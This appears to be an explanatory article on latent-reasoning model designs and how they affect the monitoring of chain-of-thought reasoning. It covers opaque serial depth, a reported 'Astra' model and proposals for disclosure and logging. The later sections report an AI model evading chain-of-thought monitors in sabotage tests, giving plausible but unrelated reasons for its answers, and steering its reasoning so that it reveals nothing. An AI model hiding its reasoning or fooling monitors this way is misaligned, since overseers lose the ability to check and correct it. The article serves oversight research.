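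*SIM-CoT* (2025) also constrains the intermediate steps. During training, a separate decoder tries to produce the text of each step from the corresponding thought. For John's problem, it would have to get 3\*400=1200 from the first thought and 1200/20=60 from the second. The developer removes the decoder after training, so running the model takes no extra compute. Of the three methods, this one gives an overseer the best reason to expect readable content in the vectors, at least until further training changes how the model uses them.

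### How continuous thoughts compare with text

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 with several of these methods, so most of them have two sets of results. The arithmetic problems are from GSM8k. The logic problems are from ProsQA, a dataset by Hao and colleagues in which the model must find a path through statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

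| Method | Arithmetic, Hao and colleagues | Arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues | Logic, Hao and colleagues | Logic, Aswal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 41.9 | 77.5 | 79.0 |
| CODI | – | 41.8 | – | 80.0 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 35.7 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Pause tokens, trained in Coconut's stages | 24.1 | 26.4 | 96.6 | 95.4 |
| Coconut's stages with nothing in place of the text | 21.6 | – | 95.5 | – |
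| Direct answer | 16.5 | – | 76.7 | – |

In both studies, Coconut scored nine or ten points higher on arithmetic than the pause-token version. The two went through the same stages and differ mainly in that Coconut feeds a hidden state back to the first layer, so the gap shows how much that feedback helps. The pause tokens added only 2.5 points over having nothing in their place. This is about as direct a comparison of parallel and serial computation as anyone has made, although it doesn't cover abstract tokens.

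On the logic problems, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but the continuous thoughts contributed little to that gain. A model trained in the same stages but without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%. After this training, a model can evidently solve nearly all of these problems in one pass.

This weakens a well-known claim about continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues argued that a single thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model searches many paths in parallel, whereas text would commit it to one. In their main example, the model could go from "Alex" to four categories. When they made it switch to words after one thought, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a category that followed from another of the four, so the first thought hadn't committed it to "lempus".

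Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-token version, which has no feedback. When they kept the feedback but shuffled the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule. Continuous thoughts may still be able to hold several paths at once, but this pattern isn't good evidence that they do.

CODI matched written reasoning on arithmetic, so models this small don't always need readable text to get their best result. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces Coconut and CODI on larger models, but the largest has only four billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek V3, the model used in the filler experiments. Training is one obstacle to scaling up, because Coconut has to compute its thoughts one after another, whereas a model can train on every token of a written solution at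 once.

### Mixtures of tokens

Soft thinking falls between a token and a continuous thought. Suppose a model has written "3\*400=" and gives 70% to 1200 and 30% to 120, with each number as a single token. Normally it would pick one. With soft thinking, it feeds back a blend of the two embeddings, 0.7 of the first and 0.3 of the second. In general, the next input is

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_{v} p(v)\, e(v)$$

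where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, $e(v)$ is its embedding and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The reasoning still passes through the vocabulary, so an overseer who records the probabilities can see which words went into the blend.

*Soft Thinking* (2025) introduces the method and reports better accuracy and shorter output on math and coding problems with no extra training. According to *SofT-GRPO* (2025), models can interpret the blends without being trained on them because an average of word embeddings stays within the region that the embeddings span. A model's reasoning can still deteriorate or become repetitive when it receives an unfamiliar blend.

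*Soft Thinking* attributes the gains to parallel exploration, since a blend keeps several options open. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) contradicts this. In its tests, several models mostly followed the most probable token in the blend and largely ignored the rest. In the example, the model would carry on almost as if it had written 1200. Adding randomness to the blends improved results on eight benchmarks, which suggests that models using the plain method settled on the most probable token too quickly.

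If one word dominates each blend, an overseer who lists the top words should get something close to an ordinary chain of thought. But these models had never trained on blends. Rewarding correct answers with soft thinking switched on could teach a model to use the lower-weighted words as well.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer adds depth at each position without adding any positions. The best-known example is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) describes its three parts. The first group of layers, $E$, turns the text into vectors and runs once. A core group, $R$, runs $r$ times with the same weights, and a final group, $H$, turns the result into probabilities for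 the next token. Leaving out some details,

$$p = H(\underbrace{R(\cdots R}_{r \text{ times}}(E(x))\cdots))$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $p$ is the list of probabilities. If the three groups have $a$, $b$ and $c$ layers, the depth is $a + rb + c$. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose how many to run. The reasoning happens in the vectors that pass from one loop to the next, and it happens for every token, including those in an ordinary chain of thought. According to a press report, OpenAI's Astra uses this design.

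More loops improved Huginn's results on reasoning tests, up to the amount of computation a model with 50 billion parameters would normally use. Geiping and colleagues also argue that loops can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. But in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Huginn did worse on GSM8k without written reasoning, however many loops the researchers tried. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly they scored the answers. Huginn is only one fairly small model, so this result is weak evidence about what a larger one could do.

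Each loop also takes another full run through the shared layers, so the delay before each token grows with the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). The memory needed for earlier hidden states usually grows at the same rate. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep the number of loops low, whatever they think about oversight.

Some designs combine loops with continuous thoughts. The model in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) produces a block of hidden states for every reasoning step at once, then improves all the blocks with each loop. Training ties each block to the text of one step, much as in SIM-CoT. The length of the serial chain depends on the number of loops, so an overseer would learn little about how many dependent steps the model can take by counting the blocks.

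### A hidden state beside every word

Continuous thoughts replace the text, but a model can also keep writing and send a hidden state along with each word. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, built a model that does this. Its input at position $t$ is

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the last-layer hidden state from the previous position, $e_t$ is the embedding of the token the model just sampled, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. $\sigma$ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each entry in the transformed hidden state gets through.

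A standard model that writes $T$ tokens already has a serial chain of about $TL$ layers, since each token is fed back into the bottom layer, and the full-bandwidth model's chain is about the same length. But the full-bandwidth model can pass a whole vector along the chain at each step, not just a token. When it writes 1200, it could also pass on a second candidate answer or a plan for the next ten steps, and none of this need show in the text.

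Earlier designs of this type were slow to train because each position had to wait for the one before it. Wang and colleagues instead ran the whole text through the model up to three times, feeding the hidden states from each run into the next, shifted one position along. They spent three quarters of the training on ordinary single runs. With at most two runs, the feedback became unstable beyond the length used in training, but using three runs in 3% of the batches fixed this.

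They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The table shows results for the models trained on 200 billion tokens and then trained further to follow instructions. The first two tests are math and the other two are programming. All the models could write out their reasoning. The middle column shows the full-bandwidth model with its feedback switched off.

| Test | Standard model | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on |
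|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 62.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 45.6 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| MBPP | 38.6 | 38.4 | 39.8 |

The feedback raised scores on all four tests by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The rest of the advantage over the standard model came from the training, which used 28% more computation before the instruction stage. In a run with 400 billion tokens and the same schedule, the feedback was less helpful on every test and slightly lowered the MATH-500 score. The gains are modest, but the feedback adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate each token, so developers would have little reason to leave it out if it kept working in larger models.

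This design could mislead an overseer more than Coconut does, because a full-bandwidth model writes what looks like a normal chain of thought, while Coconut's missing text makes it obvious that something is hidden. Before the instruction training, and with no worked examples in the prompt, the full-bandwidth model often wrote shorter reasoning when the feedback was on, as if some of the reasoning had moved into the vectors. The effect was weaker after that training, perhaps because the model had learned from solutions that ordinary models wrote out in full. Wang and colleagues suggest that training it on its own output instead might keep the reasoning short.

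## When a reasoning step counts as readable: bottlenecks and opaque serial depth

A full-bandwidth model writes ordinary words but passes a hidden state along with each one, and a looped transformer's loops leave no trace in the text. An overseer can't tell from either model's output how much reasoning is missing from it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure opacity from a model's design. They look for interpretable bottlenecks, which are points that the computation must pass through in a form people can understand. The longest chain of computation steps that passes through no such point is the model's opaque serial depth.

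### Counting steps

The term comes from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Counting layers gives a rough idea of depth, but people can disagree about what a layer is. For example, an attention step involves more work than a simple rescaling, which might or might not count as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead.

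The definition of opaque serial depth treats the model as a circuit of gates, each of which performs one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a fixed function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so they make the circuit wider but not deeper.

The paper's small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the results (two steps) and applies a function (one step). The addition takes two steps because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. The output needs three more steps, so the depth is 2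 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, so widening a model adds little to its depth.

Different circuits can compute the same function $f$, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the model's parameter count. Without a size limit, a lookup table of every possible input and its answer would make any model look shallow.

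The last step is to mark the readable points. For each readable point $u$, let $f_u$ be the function that computes it from the earlier readable points. Then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\ \text{Depth}(f_u)$$

In John's problem, the written number 1200 splits the computation into two stretches, one before it and one after it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch, not the total. A standard transformer can therefore write thousands of words of reasoning and still have the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass, as long as the words count as readable.

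Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so all published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model they analysed, which has one billion parameters and 26 layers, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. They also released a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, though its figures are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand.

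Theorists believe that shallow circuits can neither track a long series of rearrangements, as described earlier, nor plan when the results of each action are uncertain. If they are right about planning, a model with low opaque serial depth would struggle to make a long plan without writing some of it down.

### Two tests of a readable point

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and no formal definition settles this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide.

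One way to test whether a reasoning step is readable is to check whether people can use it to answer questions about the computation. For example, a researcher can add a hint to some prompts, show only the reasoning to a second model, and ask it which prompts had the hint. In a harder version, the researcher picks a task that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, then tells the model to do the task while hiding some behaviour from a monitor. Models have mostly struggled to do both at once, which suggests that their written reasoning is readable.

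The other is to look at what training encouraged. A step is likely to be readable if training pushed it directly towards imitating human writing or looking good to people, and only weakly towards anything else. Ordinary chains of thought do well on this test. Reinforcement learning for correct answers adds a competing pressure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still too weak to make the text unreadable, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

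They also count the blends used in soft thinking as readable, because these consist of ordinary tokens and the method doesn't change the model's training. They expect continuous thoughts to be unreadable if training only made them useful for solving problems. By the same logic, SIM-CoT's thoughts should have a stronger claim to being readable than Coconut's, since a decoder had to recover the written steps from them during training. Abstract tokens have a weak claim because they start from random embeddings and nothing afterwards ties them to human meanings.

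The two tests can give different results. The odd words in o3's reasoning come from a model that learned English from people, but a reader may still be unable to answer questions about them. Conversely, Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied continuous thoughts and found the numbers 30, 40 and 70 in hidden states that nobody had trained to be readable, so a person could have answered some questions about that computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a tool that matches vectors to words could make continuous thoughts count as readable, but they assume in their calculations that it can't. With six thoughts, this assumption makes the opaque serial depth about six times as large.

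Even a readable point shows only the state of the computation at one moment. A text diffusion model, for example, drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it in rounds. If the answer is 8 in one draft and 7 in the next, a reader can see that it changed but not why. Chains of thought are usually more informative because models learn from people who explain their steps, but the depth figure doesn't measure this.

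### Redwood's four conditions

An overseer can only ask questions about a model that already exists. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a rule that a company could apply before training, when it is cheaper to change course. They did this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt, who ran the filler experiments described earlier, is one of them. Their rule develops the training test. It is strict about a model's design but lenient about reinforcement learning. A reasoning step counts as readable if it meets four conditions:

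1. The model first learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code and images as well as text. Readable steps from other models also qualify, even if the text has become garbled.
2. The outputs come only from the vocabulary that the model learned in this way, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as the one that ends a text.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.
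4. Training doesn't send error signals back through the tokens, as it does with Coconut's continuous thoughts.

Abstract tokens don't count as readable because they add new symbols to the vocabulary, and neither do continuous thoughts, which aren't limited to a vocabulary. Soft-thinking blends don't count either, because a mixture of 1200 and 120 never appeared in the ordinary text the model was trained on, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept them. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the words may count as readable but the hidden states beside them don't, so an opaque path runs from the first word to the last.

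The condition about different kinds of data closes a loophole. Suppose a developer trained one program to turn each hidden state into a long passage of English and another to turn the passage back into a hidden state. All of the model's reasoning would then pass through English text. But if the passages were long enough to reproduce the hidden states almost exactly, the English would only be a code for the numbers, and the model would be doing the same computation as one with continuous thoughts.

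Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and circuits of up to $10^{26}$ gates. This makes their circuits shallower. Their bound for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is 1,954 steps, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

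### The same model with different kinds of reasoning

For one forward pass of a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate formula

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the number of entries in each hidden state and $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer has to do this several times across the hidden state, and attention also adds up values from the whole text. The 17 covers sums within attention and various small operations.

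Take a model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens. Since $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ and $\log_2 131{,}072 = 17$, one pass has a depth of

$$32 \times (4 \times 12 + 17 + 17) = 32 \times 82 = 2{,}624$$

Doubling the length of the text would add only 32 steps, one for each layer. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

The table shows what the same model's opaque serial depth would be if it reasoned in different ways. The last column uses an alternative rule that Sheffield and colleagues discuss, under which any step counts as readable if it passes on only a few bits.

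| Kind of reasoning | Passes in the longest opaque chain | Redwood's main rule | Few-bits rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of any length, readable or drifted | 1 | 2,624 | 2,624 |
| Fixed pause tokens, any number | 1 | 2,624 | 2,624 |
| Whole pass looped four times | 4 | 10,496 | 10,496 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 6 | 15,744 | 15,744 |
| 100 abstract tokens | 100 | 262,400 | 2,624 |

These figures follow Redwood's shortcut of multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of opaque steps. The shortcut leaves out the final pass, which turns the last opaque step into the first word of the answer. Including it would add 2,624 to each row for continuous thoughts and abstract tokens, bringing the figure for six thoughts to 18,368.

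Adding pause tokens leaves the opaque serial depth at 2,624 because they can't carry a result back to the first layer. The figure for the looped model applies if the model repeats all of its layers. A model like Huginn repeats only a core group of layers, so its depth grows less with each loop.

Abstract tokens have by far the largest figure mainly because the example has more of them. A hundred continuous thoughts would also give 262,400. But the step counts are realistic, since the Coconut and CODI models described earlier use six thoughts, and Ramji and colleagues allow up to 128 abstract tokens.

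If a full-bandwidth model of this size wrote 1,000 words, with one token each, its opaque serial depth would be about 2.6 million. A standard model that wrote the same words would go through about as many steps in total, but the words would divide them into stretches of 2,624 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems that, like the standard model, can reason at length but only in short opaque stretches.

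### Counting bits instead

The few-bits rule brings the figure for abstract tokens back down to 2,624, because a choice among 64 symbols carries at most 6 bits. A continuous thought in the example contains 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits. All 100 abstract tokens together carry at most 600 bits, less than 1% of the capacity of one continuous thought. A model probably uses only part of that capacity, but the gap is still very large.

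This rule is attractive because it needs much less judgement. An auditor can count the bits a design passes from one step to the next without deciding whether a new training method has changed what the tokens mean. The rule also limits how much a model can carry forward. With 6 bits per step, a model can't pass along several detailed plans at once, though it might with a continuous thought.

Its weakness is that it ignores whether anyone can read the bits. One bit can record a decision to sabotage a task, and several hundred could hold a short plan. The tokens also let the model start each new pass from an earlier result, so it could build a long plan over many passes. The model with abstract tokens may therefore do as many dependent steps as one that reasons in English, but an overseer would see only tokens like "C AE F A".

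Sheffield and colleagues recognise this problem but defend the rule on practical grounds, because continuous thoughts might surpass written reasoning at a much smaller training scale than abstract tokens would. If so, a rule that caught only continuous thoughts would still catch the designs companies were most likely to use. The results so far don't clearly support this. Ramji and colleagues' abstract tokens roughly matched English reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter model, whereas the tests of Coconut and CODI described earlier stop at four billion parameters.

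The rule also has a loophole. A developer could build a model that does a huge computation in one pass, stores thousands of bits of results in its cache of earlier hidden states, and then releases them a few at a time over the next several thousand passes. Each step would look narrow, but the model would behave like one with no limit. To prevent this, a formal version of the rule would need to limit the total number of bits relative to the amount of computation, or stop any one pass from using far more computation than the average.

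Using both rules together would be stricter, excluding abstract tokens as well as designs that produce thousands of ordinary words in parallel. Redwood's main rule accepts some text diffusion models of this kind, even though Sheffield and colleagues suspect these models' drafts will be harder to follow than a normal chain of thought. But a narrow channel might lead a model to pack hidden meanings into its few tokens. Sheffield and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give this argument.

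### What the depth figure misses

Redwood's rule counts text as readable even after its meaning has drifted. If reinforcement learning turned a model's English into strings that nobody could follow, or if the model hid messages in normal-looking text, its opaque serial depth would stay at 2,624. The figure would not have changed when o3 began to write phrases like "synergy customizing illusions".

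Sheffield and colleagues made this choice deliberately. Nobody can be sure before training whether a model's text will drift, so a rule that depended on drift would not help decide which models to train. A company that had to keep its model's text legible to get a low figure would also have a reason to train the model to write text that looks like clean English. This training might preserve the meaning if the drift were random, but it could also produce neat explanations that had little to do with how the model reached its answers, which an overseer might find harder to spot than gibberish.

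The measure also doesn't capture how well a model uses its depth, which only limits how many dependent steps are possible. Filler tokens almost doubled DeepSeek V3's score on the systems of equations described earlier without adding depth. Better training can have a similar effect if it teaches a model to fit more reasoning into the same number of layers.

The figure is sometimes too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually large depth because each of its 61 layers adjusts a table of 16 numbers in two long series of steps. Each series adds about 100 steps to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. By comparison, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The adjustments involve no learned parameters, so they can't contain hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest excluding such operations from the count when a company can show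 how little computation they involve.

Kimi-K3 is a harder case. Its depth is high for its number of layers because it uses a different kind of attention, which passes information along the text through a running summary. The extra steps do use learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth reached by stacking more layers.

These errors are small compared with the differences the measure is meant to detect. In the example, switching from text to 100 opaque steps multiplies the depth by 100. Ordinary scaling is much slower. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use for each token:

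$$\text{depth} \propto N^{1/4}$$

A model with 16 times as many parameters would be only about twice as deep. If training budgets keep growing at their recent pace, depth would double every three or four years. An overseer could therefore use depth to notice a change of design, even if it is too crude a measure to rank two standard transformers.

Depth is also of little use for measuring opacity in groups of models. Suppose several models already use continuous thoughts, and their developer then lets them exchange hidden states instead of written messages. Depth might not increase much, but far more computation would happen without any readable bottleneck. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the largest total amount of computation done by any group of models with no readable text separating them.

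### The case of Astra

The measure is hard to apply from outside, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

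Many critics worried about where the change might lead. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that some experts saw Astra as a dangerous step towards models with opaque reasoning. Some also thought no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because others would follow. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper with Korbak and others that urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

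Describing Astra as having "recurrent depth" isn't enough to determine how opaque it is. A model that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as one with 120 ordinary layers. But if a looped model's early loops can read hidden states that later loops produced at previous positions, an opaque path could grow with every token, much as in a full-bandwidth transformer.

Pachocki's statement that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would rule out the extreme version. If GPT-4 had the depth of the example model, Astra could have at most 5,248 steps, which is equal to two full loops and far short of 100 continuous thoughts. But GPT-4 may not be the best comparison, because Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as they were.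 At the usual pace of scaling, a doubling alone would have taken three or four years.

Better evidence about how Astra behaves comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It reports tests, much like the question test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or which steps it had used to solve a math problem. When the second model saw only the prompt and the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, but it did better when it saw only Astra's actions and answers.

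Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty, or left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those cases, OpenAI's change to the prompt had influenced Astra's answer, but Astra gave a plausible reason that seemed unrelated to the change.

Astra also became much better at tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI tested this by turning the reasoning off, a setting it doesn't currently plan to offer customers. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as before in this setting, measured by how long they take a person. We have no established way to convert depth into task length, so nobody can say whether doubling or tripling the depth could have caused such a large jump.

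Astra's control over its own reasoning also increased sharply. OpenAI gave it ordinary test questions along with an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer, so an overseer who read only that chain would have learned nothing about how Astra reached it.

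This control has limits. If a task needed written reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to disguise that reasoning as text about something else. In one set of sabotage tests, it became much better at evading monitors that were given only its chain of thought, but it hardly ever evaded a sensitive monitor that was built for those tests and was also given its actions. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did less well, and sometimes didn't rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team.

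The evidence points to several possible causes of these changes, including the loops. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's increased control over its reasoning, which grew during reinforcement learning. That statement doesn't cover the improvement in what Astra can do without writing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes do improve this ability, and so does lower perplexity, meaning the model predicts text more accurately before any further training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues from several sources that perplexity has a consistent effect and that loops can add to it.

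One plausible explanation is that Astra can do more in a single pass, so it needs to write less and its monitors have less to read. Loops could have contributed to this, but better training might have changed a standard transformer in the same direction. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, although the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought at all.

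The system card shows that control over reasoning rose along with ability without written reasoning. This correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, and OpenAI was still investigating when it released the model. The best test would be to train two models on the same data with the same methods, give only one of them loops, and compare how much each can do without written reasoning. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't isolate the effect of loops because their training also differs.

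OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the September results may not apply to it. Later versions could still help explain the change. If a new version had the same depth as the old one but could do much more without writing, added depth couldn't be the reason for the improvement. Outsiders would need to know the depth of each version to make this comparison.

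### What companies could disclose

A week after the Astra report, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to publish this kind of information regularly. The proposal covers all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that companies use only internally. Prototypes matter because a company can abandon a risky design more easily before it has built products around it.

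Companies would report the range of opaque serial depths across these models, and outside evaluators would check the figures. The evaluators might not need to see the designs, because they could interview employees. Employees would also have a way to report false claims to the evaluators. To reveal less about a secret design, a company could report its depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, as long as it calculated both the same way.

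Pachocki made a similar comparison between Astra and GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published either design, so outsiders can't work out Astra's depth from the factor of two. He also didn't explain how OpenAI had measured depth. A comparison with Gemma 3 would have been much more useful, because anyone can calculate Gemma's depth.

Redwood Research also wants companies to share evidence about how well monitoring works on these models, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts run tests. In a typical test, a model would have an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and a monitor would try to catch the model working on the harmful task. The testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. This training would help show whether the model had only pretended to be bad at hiding its reasoning.

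These tests would cover much of what a depth figure leaves out. A model whose text had drifted would still have a low depth, but its monitors would probably start to miss things. Companies would also have to disclose whether their models exchange hidden states or store them as shared memories, because some ways of sharing them would add very little depth while letting models communicate in a form nobody can read.

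Under the proposal, each company would publish its own policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is safe to monitor, and how much monitorability it would give up for better performance. It would also say roughly how much of its research goes into such architectures. A company could still adopt any design, including continuous thoughts or abstract tokens, but outsiders would have a chance to object before it committed to one.

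## Logging: what a stored record contains and what it allows

Outsiders would learn from disclosure how a model is able to reason, but an overseer needs a record of a particular run to find out how the model reasoned during it.

### How much there is to store

A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most 17.2 bits, compared with the 65,536 bits of a hidden state with 4,096 numbers. With eight bits to a byte, 10,000 reasoning steps come to

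$$\text{tokens:}\quad 10{,}000 \times 17.2 / 8 \approx 21.5 \text{ kilobytes}$$

$$\text{hidden states:}\quad 10{,}000 \times 65{,}536 / 8 \approx 82 \text{ megabytes}$$

The second log is about 3,800 times as large. For a single run this hardly matters, but a company doing a million such runs a day would have to store 82 terabytes daily instead of 21.5 gigabytes. Current designs use far fewer steps. A full trace of 128 abstract tokens fits in 96 bytes, and six continuous thoughts of this size take 49 kilobytes.

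A model may use only a small part of these capacities. The number 1200 from John's problem fits in 11 bits, but if a continuous thought carries it, the overseer still has to store all 65,536 bits, because nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

A log of fixed pause tokens records only how many there were. If the developer always uses ten, the log adds nothing.

### Replaying a run from its tokens

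The tokens and weights of a standard transformer determine its hidden states, so an overseer who has the prompt, the weights and the token log can recompute them all. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual shortcut of feeding the prompt and the recorded output through the model together. This produces the hidden states at all positions in one pass and often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation.

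Replay works just as well when nobody can read the tokens. This matters for abstract tokens because some of the information Ramji and colleagues' model uses may be in the hidden states at those positions rather than in the symbols. A 96-byte log is enough to recover those states. For pause tokens, the overseer needs only their number and the surrounding text.

The recomputed states won't match the originals to the last digit, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding the two small numbers together and then adding 1 gives about 1.008. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the rounded result. The order a server uses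 can depend on its chips and on how many other requests it is handling.

Such differences can change what a model writes even if it always picks the most probable token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence whose next word switches from "eggs" to "butter", which may change the rest of the text. Yuan and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same math problems in 12 hardware setups. Its responses diverged on over 90% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

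An overseer who regenerates the reasoning from the prompt alone may get a chain of thought that the model never wrote during the incident. With a token log, the overseer feeds in the recorded token at every position, even where the replay would have picked a different one. Each token enters the first layer as an exact embedding, so rounding differences can build up only over the layers of a single pass.

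Replay can also expose a false log. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model's provider and an outside verifier the same random seed, which fixes the chance element in sampling. The verifier's replay matched the provider's recorded token at more than 98% of positions. From 300 tokens, the verifier could tell almost perfectly whether the provider had secretly run a compressed version of the model. The same check should work on abstract tokens, since the model samples them too.

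All of this requires the exact weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that providers may replace the model behind a name without telling anyone. A log should therefore identify the exact version, and someone has to keep a copy of that version's weights.

### When rounding differences feed back

Continuous thoughts usually involve no sampling. In principle the prompt and the weights determine them, so an overseer could recompute the reasoning instead of storing it. Rounding can differ between runs, though, which makes this doubtful. The experiments above used models that write tokens, so applying their results to continuous thoughts is an inference from how those thoughts work.

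Suppose a replayed thought differs from the original by a small amount $\delta_k$ at step $k$. The next pass stretches or shrinks this difference by some factor $g$ and adds a new rounding error $\varepsilon$, so roughly

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx g\,\delta_k + \varepsilon$$

If $g$ is 0.5, the difference never exceeds $2\varepsilon$. If $g$ is 1.5, it reaches about $21\varepsilon$ after six thoughts. After 100 thoughts the formula gives more than $10^{17}\varepsilon$, so the replay would have lost any connection to the original long before then. Both values of $g$ are invented, and the real factor probably changes from step to step.

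Text can keep small numerical differences between machines out of the model's next input. If the model gives 1200 a probability of 0.70 on one machine and 0.69 on another, its next input is usually still exactly 1200. A continuous thought passes the small difference on to the next step.

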